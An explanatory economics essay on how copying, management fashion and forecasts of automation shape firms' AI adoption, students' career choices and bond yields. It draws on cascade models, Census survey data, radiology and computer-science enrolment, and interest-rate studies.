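An information cascade begins when people do better by following others' earlier decisions than by acting on their own evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Abhijit Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described the idea independently.

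Suppose an AI tool is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Firms decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times in three, and each sees what earlier firms decided but not their trial results. A positive result doubles the odds that the tool is worthwhile, and a negative one halves them.

1. The first firm does what its own trial suggests.
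2. The second firm can work out the first one's result. If its own result disagrees, the odds are even, and we can assume that it then trusts its own trial.
3. If both adopt, the third firm knows that two trials went well, which makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour. Even if its own trial goes badly, they are still 2 to 1, so it adopts anyway.
4. The fourth firm learns nothing from the third, which would have adopted in any case. It faces the same odds of 4 to 1 and adopts too, as does every later firm.

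Two early rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. In any pair of trials, both are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise the two firms choose differently, their decisions cancel out, and the process starts again with the next pair. One cascade in five is therefore wrong. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, a firm that finds the odds even tosses a coin, and the share of wrong cascades rises to two in seven.

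Each firm still gains by copying, since its own trial would mislead it one time in three, but the group does worse than it could. If 101 firms shared their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. In Banerjee's best-known example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, one with a slightly better reputation. Ninety-nine have private tips that the other restaurant is better, but the person with the opposite tip chooses first, and all 100 end up in the worse restaurant.

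Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), with signals that were also right two times in three. Participants had to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held the reverse. Each person privately saw one ball, then announced a guess to the group and was paid cash if it was correct. In the basic version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses gave later participants a reason to ignore their own ball. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, which also produced substantial cascades. An outsider watching firms adopt AI does not know, as the experimenters did, whether the reward is for being right or for conforming.

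### Why a little evidence can end a cascade

A cascade does not get stronger as more firms join. The odds are 4 to 1 in favour after two adoptions and the same after a thousand. If an unfavourable test as reliable as one private trial is then published, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and a firm whose own trial went badly is undecided again. After two such tests the odds are even, and every firm relies on its own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when undecided firms toss coins, even a published test less reliable than a single private trial can end the cascade.

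Public evidence also improves the final outcome. In their calculations with signals that are right three times in four, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. This rises to 98 per cent with an average of ten public reports along the way.

Their most striking example is a village in New Mexico where none of the 84 growers used a new hybrid corn in 1945. It yielded three times as much as the old seed, and by 1947, 60 per cent were growing it. Two years later only 3 per cent were, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The speed of the rise and fall does not show whether this was a cascade that broke or a sensible trial with a disappointing result.

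If a cascade causes a sudden shift to AI, the shift could end just as quickly after a few well-publicised failures. How much of it would reverse depends on how many firms have already dismissed the people who did the work. If delegating work to AI is profitable because other firms do it, bad news about the tools may not be enough to make any one firm go back alone.

### Fashion and the fear of looking backward

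Eric Abrahamson's work explains why managers might follow a practice even without believing that others know better. In a 1991 article, he used "fashion" only for swings in popularity that come from people who promote management ideas for a living. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) lists these promoters as consulting firms, gurus, the business press and business schools, and describes them as racing to define what counts as progress.

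Investors, employees and customers expect a manager to be rational and up to date, but often nobody can tell which methods work. A manager can satisfy them by using methods that are widely believed to work. Because managers must appear to be making progress, no method can stay at the forefront for long. Abrahamson had earlier compared managers' choices to matters of taste, but by 1996 he also stressed that managers adopt new methods to deal with real problems and may learn something from them.

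The main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting in which workers discuss how to improve what they make. By one estimate, 90 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982. According to a later survey, more than 80 per cent of the adopters had dropped them by 1987. The number of articles about quality circles rose until 1983 and was back at its old level by 1986. Abrahamson points out that a practice can also rise and fall because a regulator first requires it and then stops, or because the problem it solved has gone away.

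Abrahamson and Lori Rosenkopf turned the pressure to conform into a mathematical model in 1993. As Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, restate it, a firm adopts when

B = I + A × n

is above zero. *I* is the profit that the firm itself expects, *n* is the number of firms that have already adopted, and *A* is ambiguity, meaning how hard it is to judge what the innovation is worth.

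In a hypothetical group of ten firms, one expects a profit of 1 from adopting and the others expect losses of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. If A = 1.1, each adopter adds 1.1 of pressure. The optimist adopts, and the resulting pressure outweighs the loss of 1 that the next firm expects. Two adopters create a pressure of 2.2, which outweighs the next firm's loss of 2, and so on until all ten have adopted, although nine expected to lose money. If A = 0.9, nobody follows the optimist. Even at 1.1, the bandwagon stops at three firms if the firm that expected to lose 3 expects to lose 4 instead. An outsider could hardly foresee such differences.

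Rosenkopf and Abrahamson simulated 20 firms that expected a loss on average. Bandwagons started only when firms disagreed enough for some optimists to go first. With too much disagreement they stopped early, because the next firm in line was too pessimistic to follow. Bandwagons still occurred when firms could learn what earlier adopters had earned, but gave this news less weight when ambiguity was high. A fashion can therefore survive bad results that would end a cascade, as long as the results are hard to interpret.

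### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) used the same data to calculate a six-survey average of 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees.

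Other surveys give higher figures because they ask different people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the share at 18 per cent of firms around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that about 41 per cent of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI. But the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so a firm that counts as an adopter may have delegated very little to AI.

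Changing a survey question can also make adoption appear to jump when it has not. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that measured adoption rose from about 10 to about 18 per cent when the Bureau began asking about any business function. Since October 19, 2026, after an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead. Willison recalls a chart from September 2025 that seemed to show large companies retreating from AI. A year later their use was clearly rising.

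### Plans compared with actual use

If firms mostly talked about AI to look modern, their plans should run ahead of what they do. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and has lately been close to expectations. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share to grow by more than 25 per cent, but it grew by 14 per cent. At the end of 2025, just over 20 per cent of firms expected to use AI, and just over 21 per cent did so by the second quarter of 2026.

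Predictions of AI use were off by no more than two percentage points on average, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. An error of that size is small today but was large in 2023, when only about 4 per cent of firms used AI.

These results count against the idea that AI plans are mostly for show, at least in a government survey that investors do not read. They are weaker evidence about copying, since a firm that intends to adopt AI because its competitors have done so can still forecast its own behaviour accurately. The survey also covers firms' own plans, while the argument about expectations depends on what firms think others will do.

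### Job cuts made before AI does the work

In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed about a thousand executives and found that many more had cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do than because of AI already in use.

Such cuts barely appear in broader surveys. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected it to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while employees expected an increase of 0.5 per cent. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.0 per cent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment, 2.3 per cent reported that it had increased it, and 95.7 per cent reported no change. Tabarrok finds this reassuring,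 and for the economy as a whole it is. But the question was about the effect of *using* AI, so a firm that had dismissed people before the tools were ready could truthfully have answered "no change".

Cuts of this kind could set off a cascade based on very little evidence. In the example with trials, a firm that adopts reveals that its trial went well. When a company like Block dismisses thousands of people, other firms may likewise assume that its AI can do the work those people did. But if the company acted only on a forecast, it had no such result to reveal. The mistake can come to light quickly. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and in 2025 it started hiring people for customer service again.

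### Copying or better technology?

AI systems have improved very quickly since 2023, and that alone could explain why more firms use them. AI News cites controlled trials in customer support and professional services that found real productivity gains, mostly among less experienced staff. Adoption is also highest where AI is likely to be most useful. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds much more adoption in knowledge-intensive industries, and Yotzov and colleagues find more in productive firms. Adoption driven purely by fashion would be less likely to follow usefulness in this way, although large and successful firms may also care more about their image.

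The history of quality circles suggests that a better test is whether firms keep using AI. The total number of users can rise even while many firms try it and give up. The Census Bureau surveys the same firms every twelve weeks, so it could count how many stop and check whether those that adopted soon after their competitors stop more often. They should if copying matters much, while firms that adopted because a new model could do their work should mostly keep using it.

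### Whether copying hides slowing down or restores it

In the bandwagon equation, the pressure on a firm to adopt AI depends on how many others have already adopted it. Firms under that pressure behave much like those in the delegation example that watch the current number of adopters, so slowing down should reappear with this kind of copying, provided that firms can also drop AI.

Greater ambiguity makes each firm respond more strongly to the others (a higher *k*) and need fewer of them before it follows (a lower *c*). Suppose 5 per cent of firms delegate, with *k* = 6 and *c* = 0.541. If ambiguity then rises by half, *k* becomes 9 and *c* becomes 0.36. Adoption rises only to 6.6 per cent, but the recovery rate falls from 0.36 to 0.22 a year. If ambiguity rose by about three quarters, the low state would disappear. A fashion could thus push an industry over a fold even if the technology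 and its price stayed the same. The recovery rate would fall beforehand if the pressure built up over years, but there would be no time to see this if it built up within weeks.

In a cascade, by contrast, the odds against AI stay at 4 to 1 while firms hold back because two early ones rejected it. If a firm adopts AI by accident and the others know it was an accident, none of them follow, however close the next piece of public evidence is. The recovery rate should therefore not fall before that evidence arrives. Fear of being left behind can also hide the slowing if firms respond to consultants' forecasts of adoption rather than to adoption itself.

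Copying probably restores more slowing down than it removes, because firms can most easily copy what others have visibly done. When researchers asked Iowa farmers why they had adopted hybrid corn, the most common answer was that their neighbours had. The Census figures are not yet much use for checking whether this holds for AI, because a change of wording in November 2025 split them into one series of a little over two years and another of less than one. Adoption also rose over both periods, so there was no steady level for it to return to after a disturbance.

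## Giving up human skills in expectation of automation

A firm that regrets handing work to AI can go back only if it can still find people who know how to do it. That depends on what students chose to learn years earlier. Students choosing an occupation care about what it will pay over the coming decades, so a convincing forecast of automation can keep them away before anyone in the occupation has lost a job. If enough of them stay away, firms may turn to AI because so few people have the skill, making the forecast come true.

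### What a forecast does to a student's choice

Suppose an occupation pays 20,000 a year more than a student's next-best option, takes equally long to learn, and offers a 30-year career. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the extra pay is worth about 310,000 at the start of that career. But if AI takes over the work after six years and leaves the student 40,000 a year worse off from then on than in the other occupation, the student loses about 310,000 overall. A student who weighs the two outcomes by their probability will choose the other occupation once automation seems more likely than not, even if current pay has not changed.

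People already in the occupation have less reason to react, because they have finished their training and can keep earning the higher pay until AI arrives.

Uncertainty about a skill's future value may be enough to deter students from learning it. *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Palazzo, 2026) presents a model in which cautious people avoid training whose value under AI is hard to judge. In the model, this lowers employment in the most uncertain field by up to 7 per cent.

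### Do students follow current pay or future pay?

In *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976), the economist Richard Freeman explained engineering enrolment without any such foresight. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) sets out the steps:

1. Demand for engineers jumps, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958. New engineers need four years of training, so at first only pay rises.
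2. The high pay attracts more students.
3. Four years later they graduate, and pay drops because there are now so many engineers.
4. Enrolment falls, which leads to another shortage four years after that.

Farmers who assume that last season's price will hold produce the same cycle. Students who make the same assumption about pay would ignore a forecast of automation until automation affected pay.

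Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, let students look ahead instead. QuantEcon, an economics teaching project, works through a version in which

pay in year t = D(t) − aN(t)

N(t + k) = 0.95N(t + k − 1) + n(t),

where *N* is the number of working engineers, *n* the number of new students, *k* the years of training and D the strength of demand. The number of new students rises with the pay they expect over their careers, discounted at 5 per cent a year. They therefore care how many others are already studying, because those people will compete with them for jobs.

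In QuantEcon's calculations, a jump in demand attracts fewer students if training takes longer. The jump shrinks by a fifth each year, so 41 per cent of it remains after four years and only 11 per cent after ten. A forecast of automation has a larger effect if training takes longer, because it threatens later pay but not current pay. A student who expects AI to take over in ten years would get six years of good pay after a four-year course, and none after ten years of training.

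Both theories have some evidence. Freeman used American data from 1948 to 1972, and Syverson found in a 1988 thesis that the model followed engineering enrolment closely up to 1986. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) describes earlier research on science and engineering students as favouring the cobweb. According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, Ryoo and Rosen tried several kinds of forecast and concluded that engineering students look ahead. In their published work, they claim only that a model with "some forward-looking elements" fits the data reasonably well.

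The disagreement is hard to settle because current pay is usually a decent guide to pay in four years, so both kinds of student mostly make the same choices. Their choices would differ from each other if news about future pay arrived while current pay stayed the same. Forecasts about AI can be such news, so students' responses to them can help settle the disagreement.

### How slowly a stock of skill changes

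Suppose people leave an occupation at a rate of one thirtieth of the workforce a year, which makes the average career 30 years, and that new entrants exactly replace them. If entry then halves, the workforce after *t* years is

½ + ½e^(−t/30)

of its original size. After five years it has shrunk by only 8 per cent. If everybody instead worked for exactly 30 years, the figure would still be 8 per cent.

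That calculation starts when the smaller classes begin work. If training takes four years, the decline comes four years later when counted from the day enrolment halves.

| Years since enrolment halved | Fall in new students | Fall in workers with under five years' experience | Fall in all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 per cent | 11 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| 10 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 9 per cent |
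| 20 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 21 per cent |

Someone watching only the size of the workforce would notice little for most of a decade. The early-warning statistics would not help either, because the quarterly autocorrelation is already 0.99 in good times.

Enrolment is a more useful series, but it can drop from one autumn to the next without slowing down beforehand, because each year's students choose afresh. Slowing could appear if each class copied the one before. Ryoo and Rosen allow for some influence of last year's entry, but it would take decades of yearly data to detect a change in that influence.

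The loss is also slow to repair. If the number of entrants halved for five years and then returned to normal, half the shortfall would remain 21 years later. Closing the gap within five years would require 42 per cent more entrants than before the decline, and universities or hospitals may not have room to train them.

### Scarcity can encourage automation or attract students

When skilled people become scarce, their pay rises, and employers have more reason to replace them with AI. That makes the forecast more believable and keeps more students away. But higher pay also attracts students. In the example, suppose a shortage raises the occupation's advantage from 20,000 to 25,000 a year. The student would then accept up to a 58 per cent chance of automation, instead of 50 per cent. So the shortage discourages the student on balance only if it raises that chance by more than eight percentage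 points.

This seems most likely where AI can nearly do the work and cost is the main obstacle to using it. Where the law requires a qualified person to sign off, a shortage of qualified people may only make them more expensive.

Both forces depend on scarcity, which takes about a decade to develop. In the meantime, later students can see whether the forecast is coming true.

### Radiology since 2016

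In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training new radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better than humans within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). American radiologists still earned $571,000 on average in 2025. Radiology is therefore a good case for studying expectations, because poor pay cannot explain why students might avoid it.

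Many medical students took such forecasts seriously. Ridley's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* describes a 2018 survey of all 17 Canadian medical schools, which suggested that some students were avoiding the field for this reason. In Britain, about half of the 484 students in *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* were less likely to consider radiology because of AI. A 2026 survey of 401 Canadian students and residents, summarised by the imaging company RT Medical, found that AI discouraged 33 per cent of those drawn to radiology and encouraged 13 per cent. Students who expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists were 50 per cent less likely to be interested in the field, although people with no interest in radiology may also find that forecast easier to believe.

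Yet the number of people in training did not fall. Competition for American training places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after Hinton's forecast, according to *Recent trends in diagnostic radiology application and match rates* (2026). Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports a record 1,478 places in 2026 but fewer applicants. The association of American radiology programme directors (APDR) put the number of applicants for diagnostic radiology at 2,032, down 15.5 per cent since 2023, for about 1,250 places. Because there are so many more applicants than places, a loss of interest mostly reduces competition and hardly changes how many radiologists hospitals train.

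The decline since 2023 coincides with the spread of ChatGPT, so renewed fear of AI could be part of the reason. Visa problems may also have put off foreign doctors. A change in students' expectations would not have shown up in the number of practising radiologists or trainees. Training places grew by 33 per cent between 2010 and 2025 and the number of practising radiologists by only 12 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. That left about as many radiologists per person as before.

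Hinton's forecast was therefore not self-fulfilling. The cap on training places protected entry to the profession, demand for scans kept pay high, and few hospitals handed the main work of reading scans to AI. A profession without more applicants than places would have less protection.

### Computer science and first jobs

American universities usually have no such queue for computer science, and enrolment there has fallen quickly. At four-year colleges it fell 8.1 per cent in autumn 2025, the largest one-year drop for any major since at least 2020, according to the Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows a further drop of 12.4 per cent this autumn.

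These figures count students in every year of their studies, so they understate the change among new ones. If the 2024 total consisted of four equally large classes and nobody switched subjects, the class that started in 2026 would have to be about 46 per cent smaller to produce the two declines. Some students probably did switch out, which makes the fall in new students smaller. Individual campuses can still show a drop of this size. At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 final-year students are taking computer science, compared with only 34 in the year below, according to MarketWatch (2026).

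Demographics cannot explain much of this. Total enrolment rose by 0.2 per cent this autumn, the number of 18-year-old undergraduates fell by only 0.7 per cent, and health subjects at four-year colleges grew by 6.2 per cent.

A more serious rival explanation is that students who avoid computing may be reacting to poor job prospects today, as the cobweb model predicts, rather than to fear of future automation. The Decoder's *AI tools like ChatGPT sharply reduce jobs for young workers* reports that Stanford researchers found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment by July 2025 among people aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds a 12 per cent fall among workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

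AI may not have caused all of the hiring decline either. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates that March, which made it more expensive for technology companies to expand. The Census paper describes the fall in hiring after ChatGPT as immediate, but few firms could have reorganised their work that fast. Some may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do, as executives have said of job cuts, but higher interest rates would also fit the timing.

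Whatever the reason, fewer first jobs mean that fewer people learn the work, even if enrolment recovers. The effect on the whole workforce is small at first. In the skill-stock calculation, people in their first three years of work make up 9.5 per cent of an occupation, so losing 12 per cent of them lowers the total by only 1.1 per cent.

EIG's *How students and recent grads are responding to the rise of AI* finds that students are not generally avoiding degrees that lead to AI-exposed jobs. If a general fear of AI were driving their choices, other exposed subjects should be shrinking too. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 79 per cent of the high-school students said that generative AI had not influenced whether they would study computing. Both results suggest that the weak job market for young programmers affects students' choices more than distant forecasts do, though a student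 can hardly separate the two.

The next few years should help show whether students are avoiding computing because of the current job market or because they expect automation. Today's smaller classes will start to graduate around 2029, and if employers still want junior programmers, pay for those jobs should rise. Students who follow current pay would then return to computing. If students stayed away despite good pay and plentiful jobs, expected automation would be a much better explanation.

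### Language work and apprenticeships

Evidence on translation itself is scarce, but Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023), in *This Time It's Different*, examined how young people in Switzerland searched for apprenticeships after ChatGPT appeared. Interest fell most in occupations that require a lot of language and other cognitive work. It also fell more in occupations that experts had previously considered relatively safe from automation, which suggests that young people were reacting to news about the technology.

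The number of school leavers cannot easily explain such differences between occupations within one country, and employers had had little time to replace anyone. Higher interest rates might still have hurt some occupations more than others. This is probably the clearest sign so far of young people reacting to AI in advance, but looking up an occupation takes little effort, and someone who stops doing so for a few months may still choose it.

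### Experiments that change what people believe

*Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages* (de Koning, Dur and Fouarge, 2026) reports a field experiment with 28,186 Dutch secondary-school students, some of whom were given information about job prospects and wages. In records covering up to seven years, those students chose and completed courses that led to better job opportunities and higher hourly pay. The experiment was not about AI, but it supports the first step of the argument, that beliefs about future work affect training.

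Most experiments about automation have involved people who already have an occupation, and they suggest that expecting automation leads to more training. When Lergetporer and co-authors told people how easily machines could do their jobs, willingness to take further training rose by five percentage points among those in highly automatable occupations. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), similar information made German tax-advice firms about five points more likely to plan training for their staff, from a starting level of 76 per cent. Respondents' estimates of their own chance of changing occupation rose by only 1.38 points.

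This fits the difference between workers and students in the pay example. A tax adviser can protect an existing career by learning to use AI, while a student can avoid the career altogether. Students may therefore not respond to the same information by training harder for the threatened job.

Several trials now under way test students directly. *Adapting to AI* (Chuan 2026) describes what may be the most useful one. The trial gives some undergraduates at a large state university information about how generative AI has changed various occupations, and gives others unrelated information. The researchers will then use university records to follow the students' courses, majors and graduation. Both groups face the same interest rates and job market, so if the first group avoids subjects exposed to AI more often, the information must be the reason.

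## Market prices and prediction markets as early indicators

Investors reveal what they expect of AI every day, because what they will pay for an asset depends on what they think will happen during its life. Students reveal their expectations only when they choose a course, and firms only when they reorganise. If a change in expectations can move an industry before its recovery rate falls, prices that reflect those expectations should move before the industry does. For example, shares in a legal research company could fall on the day investors decide that law firms will switch to AI, months before the first client cancels.

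Prices can also combine scattered knowledge. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, cite a 1984 study of orange juice futures, whose price depends on whether traders expect frost to damage the crop. The study suggested that these prices predict the weather better than the US National Weather Service does.

But a price reflects more than the probability of an event. Suppose a contract pays $1 if there is a recession, which has a 20 per cent chance, and people value a dollar one and a half times as much in a recession as in normal times. Ignoring interest, the contract sells for 27 cents. The extra 7 cents is a risk premium, and an observer who ignored it would overestimate the danger. The horizon matters too, because a share price reflects expected profits both next year and in 2050. A price also mostly reflects the views of people with money in that market,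 who may have little in common with the workers or managers whose behaviour one wants to predict.

### What long-term interest rates should reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. They start from how people choose between spending now and later.

Suppose a person's consumption is *c* this year and will grow at a rate *g*. An extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to them, so it is worth less the richer they are, and γ sets how fast its value falls. They also discount next year at a rate ρ out of impatience. (Here ρ is no longer a recovery rate.) Lending a dollar at a real rate *r* costs them c^(−γ) now and brings

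e^(r − ρ)(ce^g)^(−γ)

next year. If the gain were greater than the cost, people would lend more and the rate would fall. If it were smaller, they would borrow more and the rate would rise. The two are equal when

r = ρ + γg.

If there is also a yearly chance *m* of a catastrophe that leaves nobody to enjoy the repayment, lenders require an interest rate higher by *m*, so r = ρ + γg + m.

With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and growth at 1 per cent, the real rate is 2 per cent. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues take growth of 30 per cent a year as their benchmark for transformative AI, which would raise the rate to 31 per cent. With growth still at 1 per cent but a 3 per cent yearly chance of extinction, the rate would be 5 per cent. Expecting either very fast growth or possible extinction therefore raises the real rate. Since 30- to 50-year real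 rates were low in 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either such AI was unlikely within those periods or the market was badly wrong.

The figure of 31 per cent assumes that everybody is certain. Suppose instead that investors see only some chance that growth will jump from 1 to 30 per cent after 15 years and stay there for the next 15. The same formula, averaged over the two outcomes, gives these rates on a 30-year bond:

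| Chance of the boom | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 4.3 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 16.5 per cent |

The bond keeps most of its value as long as the ordinary outcome remains likely, so a one-in-five chance of an unprecedented economic boom adds only 0.7 percentage points to the interest rate. A one-in-five chance of extinction within 30 years would add about the same. A low rate is therefore good evidence that investors don't think the boom is probable, but weak evidence that they dismiss it.

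### Objections to reading rates this way

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for 89 countries and found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates. They acknowledge that yields on these bonds also include premiums for long-term risk and for being harder to sell, though they think these distortions are modest. The growth rates in their data differ by a few percentage points, so applying the result to 30 per cent growth is a long extrapolation.

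The formula also assumes that richer people value an extra dollar less. If AI makes entirely new goods available, such as a treatment that slows ageing, people may value extra money in the future as much as they do now. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a similar objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who care only about keeping up with their neighbours would also value money no less if everybody became richer together. Neither objection affects the extinction term. Uncertainty also works against a rise in interest rates, because people who fear losing their income save more.

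Forecasts of AI can raise or lower interest rates, and the direction may depend mostly on who expects to gain. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models people who compete for wealth before AI arrives, because wealth will then determine how much automated labour each controls. This competition raises one-year rates to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract of a later Maresca paper, which models growth rising from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the gains go to owners of risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income and so save more.

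### Rates in 2026

Real rates are high by recent standards. The 10-year real rate on US government bonds was 2.91 per cent on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year rate reached about 3 per cent in August, near an 18-year high, as Robertson (2026) reported in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*.

The 30-year interest rate was 2.75 per cent in March, when the Mercatus Center recorded its podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin said this was nowhere near the level that an expected boom of 30 per cent would produce, but he conceded that a rise in growth to 5 per cent would be hard to detect in interest rates.

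If the 30-year rate would have been 2 per cent without AI, a rate of 3 per cent would imply about a one-in-four chance of the boom in the table. If government deficits explain the whole extra point, it implies no chance at all. Analysts disagree about which is closer to the truth:

- Strategists at the bank ING put AI's share of the recent rise in long-term US yields at about a fifth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They attribute some 70 per cent of that share to expected productivity, so growth expectations would explain only about a seventh of the whole rise.
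- Borrowing by AI companies pushes rates up even if nobody expects faster growth. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025.
- Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames deficits. AI shares fell in early November on fears of tighter regulation, but the rate that investors expected for the ten years starting in 2036 did not fall with them.

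Brooks's test is clever but not decisive. If investors thought regulation would only delay AI, they would expect less growth in the next few years and perhaps more after 2036, so the later rate would stay the same or even rise.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

We can compare yields just before and after news about AI without having to explain their overall level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) makes this comparison for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, long-term yields fell after these releases and stayed lower for about six weeks, with declines of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities.

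They drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times to test whether chance could explain this. After they corrected for testing many kinds of bond, the fall in yields was significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039) but not over 30 (p = 0.13). The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not clearly change around the other 13, when forecasts moved later. One release came four days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, which could have distorted the average, but the results were similar when they left out any single date.

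Taken literally, the basic formula implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would total 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also consider Maresca's explanation, and another in which AI enriches wealthy people who save much of what they gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that investors were losing faith in growth. They propose that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If they were right, the price of insurance against an American default should have shown a clear pattern around the releases, but it did not.

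The result also depends on which AI models are included. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found a cumulative effect hard to distinguish from zero. Bond investors seem to react to AI news, but an observer who saw yields fall could not tell whether investors had become more or less confident that AI would take over work.

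### Share prices measure profits

Faster growth can raise or lower share prices. If profits grow at a rate g forever and the interest rate is r, a share costs 1/(r − g) times the yearly profit. With r = ρ + γg, that multiple is 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g). At ρ = 1 per cent and γ = 2, investors pay 33 times profits when growth is 2 per cent but 17 times when it is 5 per cent, because the higher interest rate outweighs the higher future profits. If γ is below 1, faster growth raises the price. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to model releases in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI companies.

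Even a perfect forecast of profits would not measure how much influence people have over a company. A company in which AI made every decision would be worth as much as one run by people if it earned the same. In the example of firms that can keep their teams or automate, profits fall from 80 to 60 when all of them automate. In other industries, delegating decisions to AI may raise profits, so with the same loss of human control, share prices could fall in one industry and rise in another.

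### What investors expected before September 1992

Currency markets offer a good test of whether prices warn of sudden change. The European Exchange Rate Mechanism kept its members' currencies within narrow bands until September 1992, when speculators forced Britain and Italy out. A country whose currency might be devalued must pay higher interest. If investors see a 2 per cent chance of a 10 per cent devaluation within a month, they require an extra 0.2 per cent for that month, or 2.4 per cent a year. An observer can therefore estimate the expected devaluation by taking the interest gap between two countries and subtracting the movement that investors expect within the band.

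Rose and Svensson (1994), in *European Exchange Rate Credibility Before the Fall*, studied such expectations using daily data going back to the start of the European Monetary System. They found few signs of doubt before late August 1992, about three weeks before the crisis, and concluded that its scale largely surprised officials and investors. The expectations had little clear connection with economic conditions, though lower inflation seemed to improve credibility. The method may have missed some doubts, since estimates that allow for sudden jumps imply a substantial chance of a realignment of the French franc even in the calm years from 1987 to 1991.

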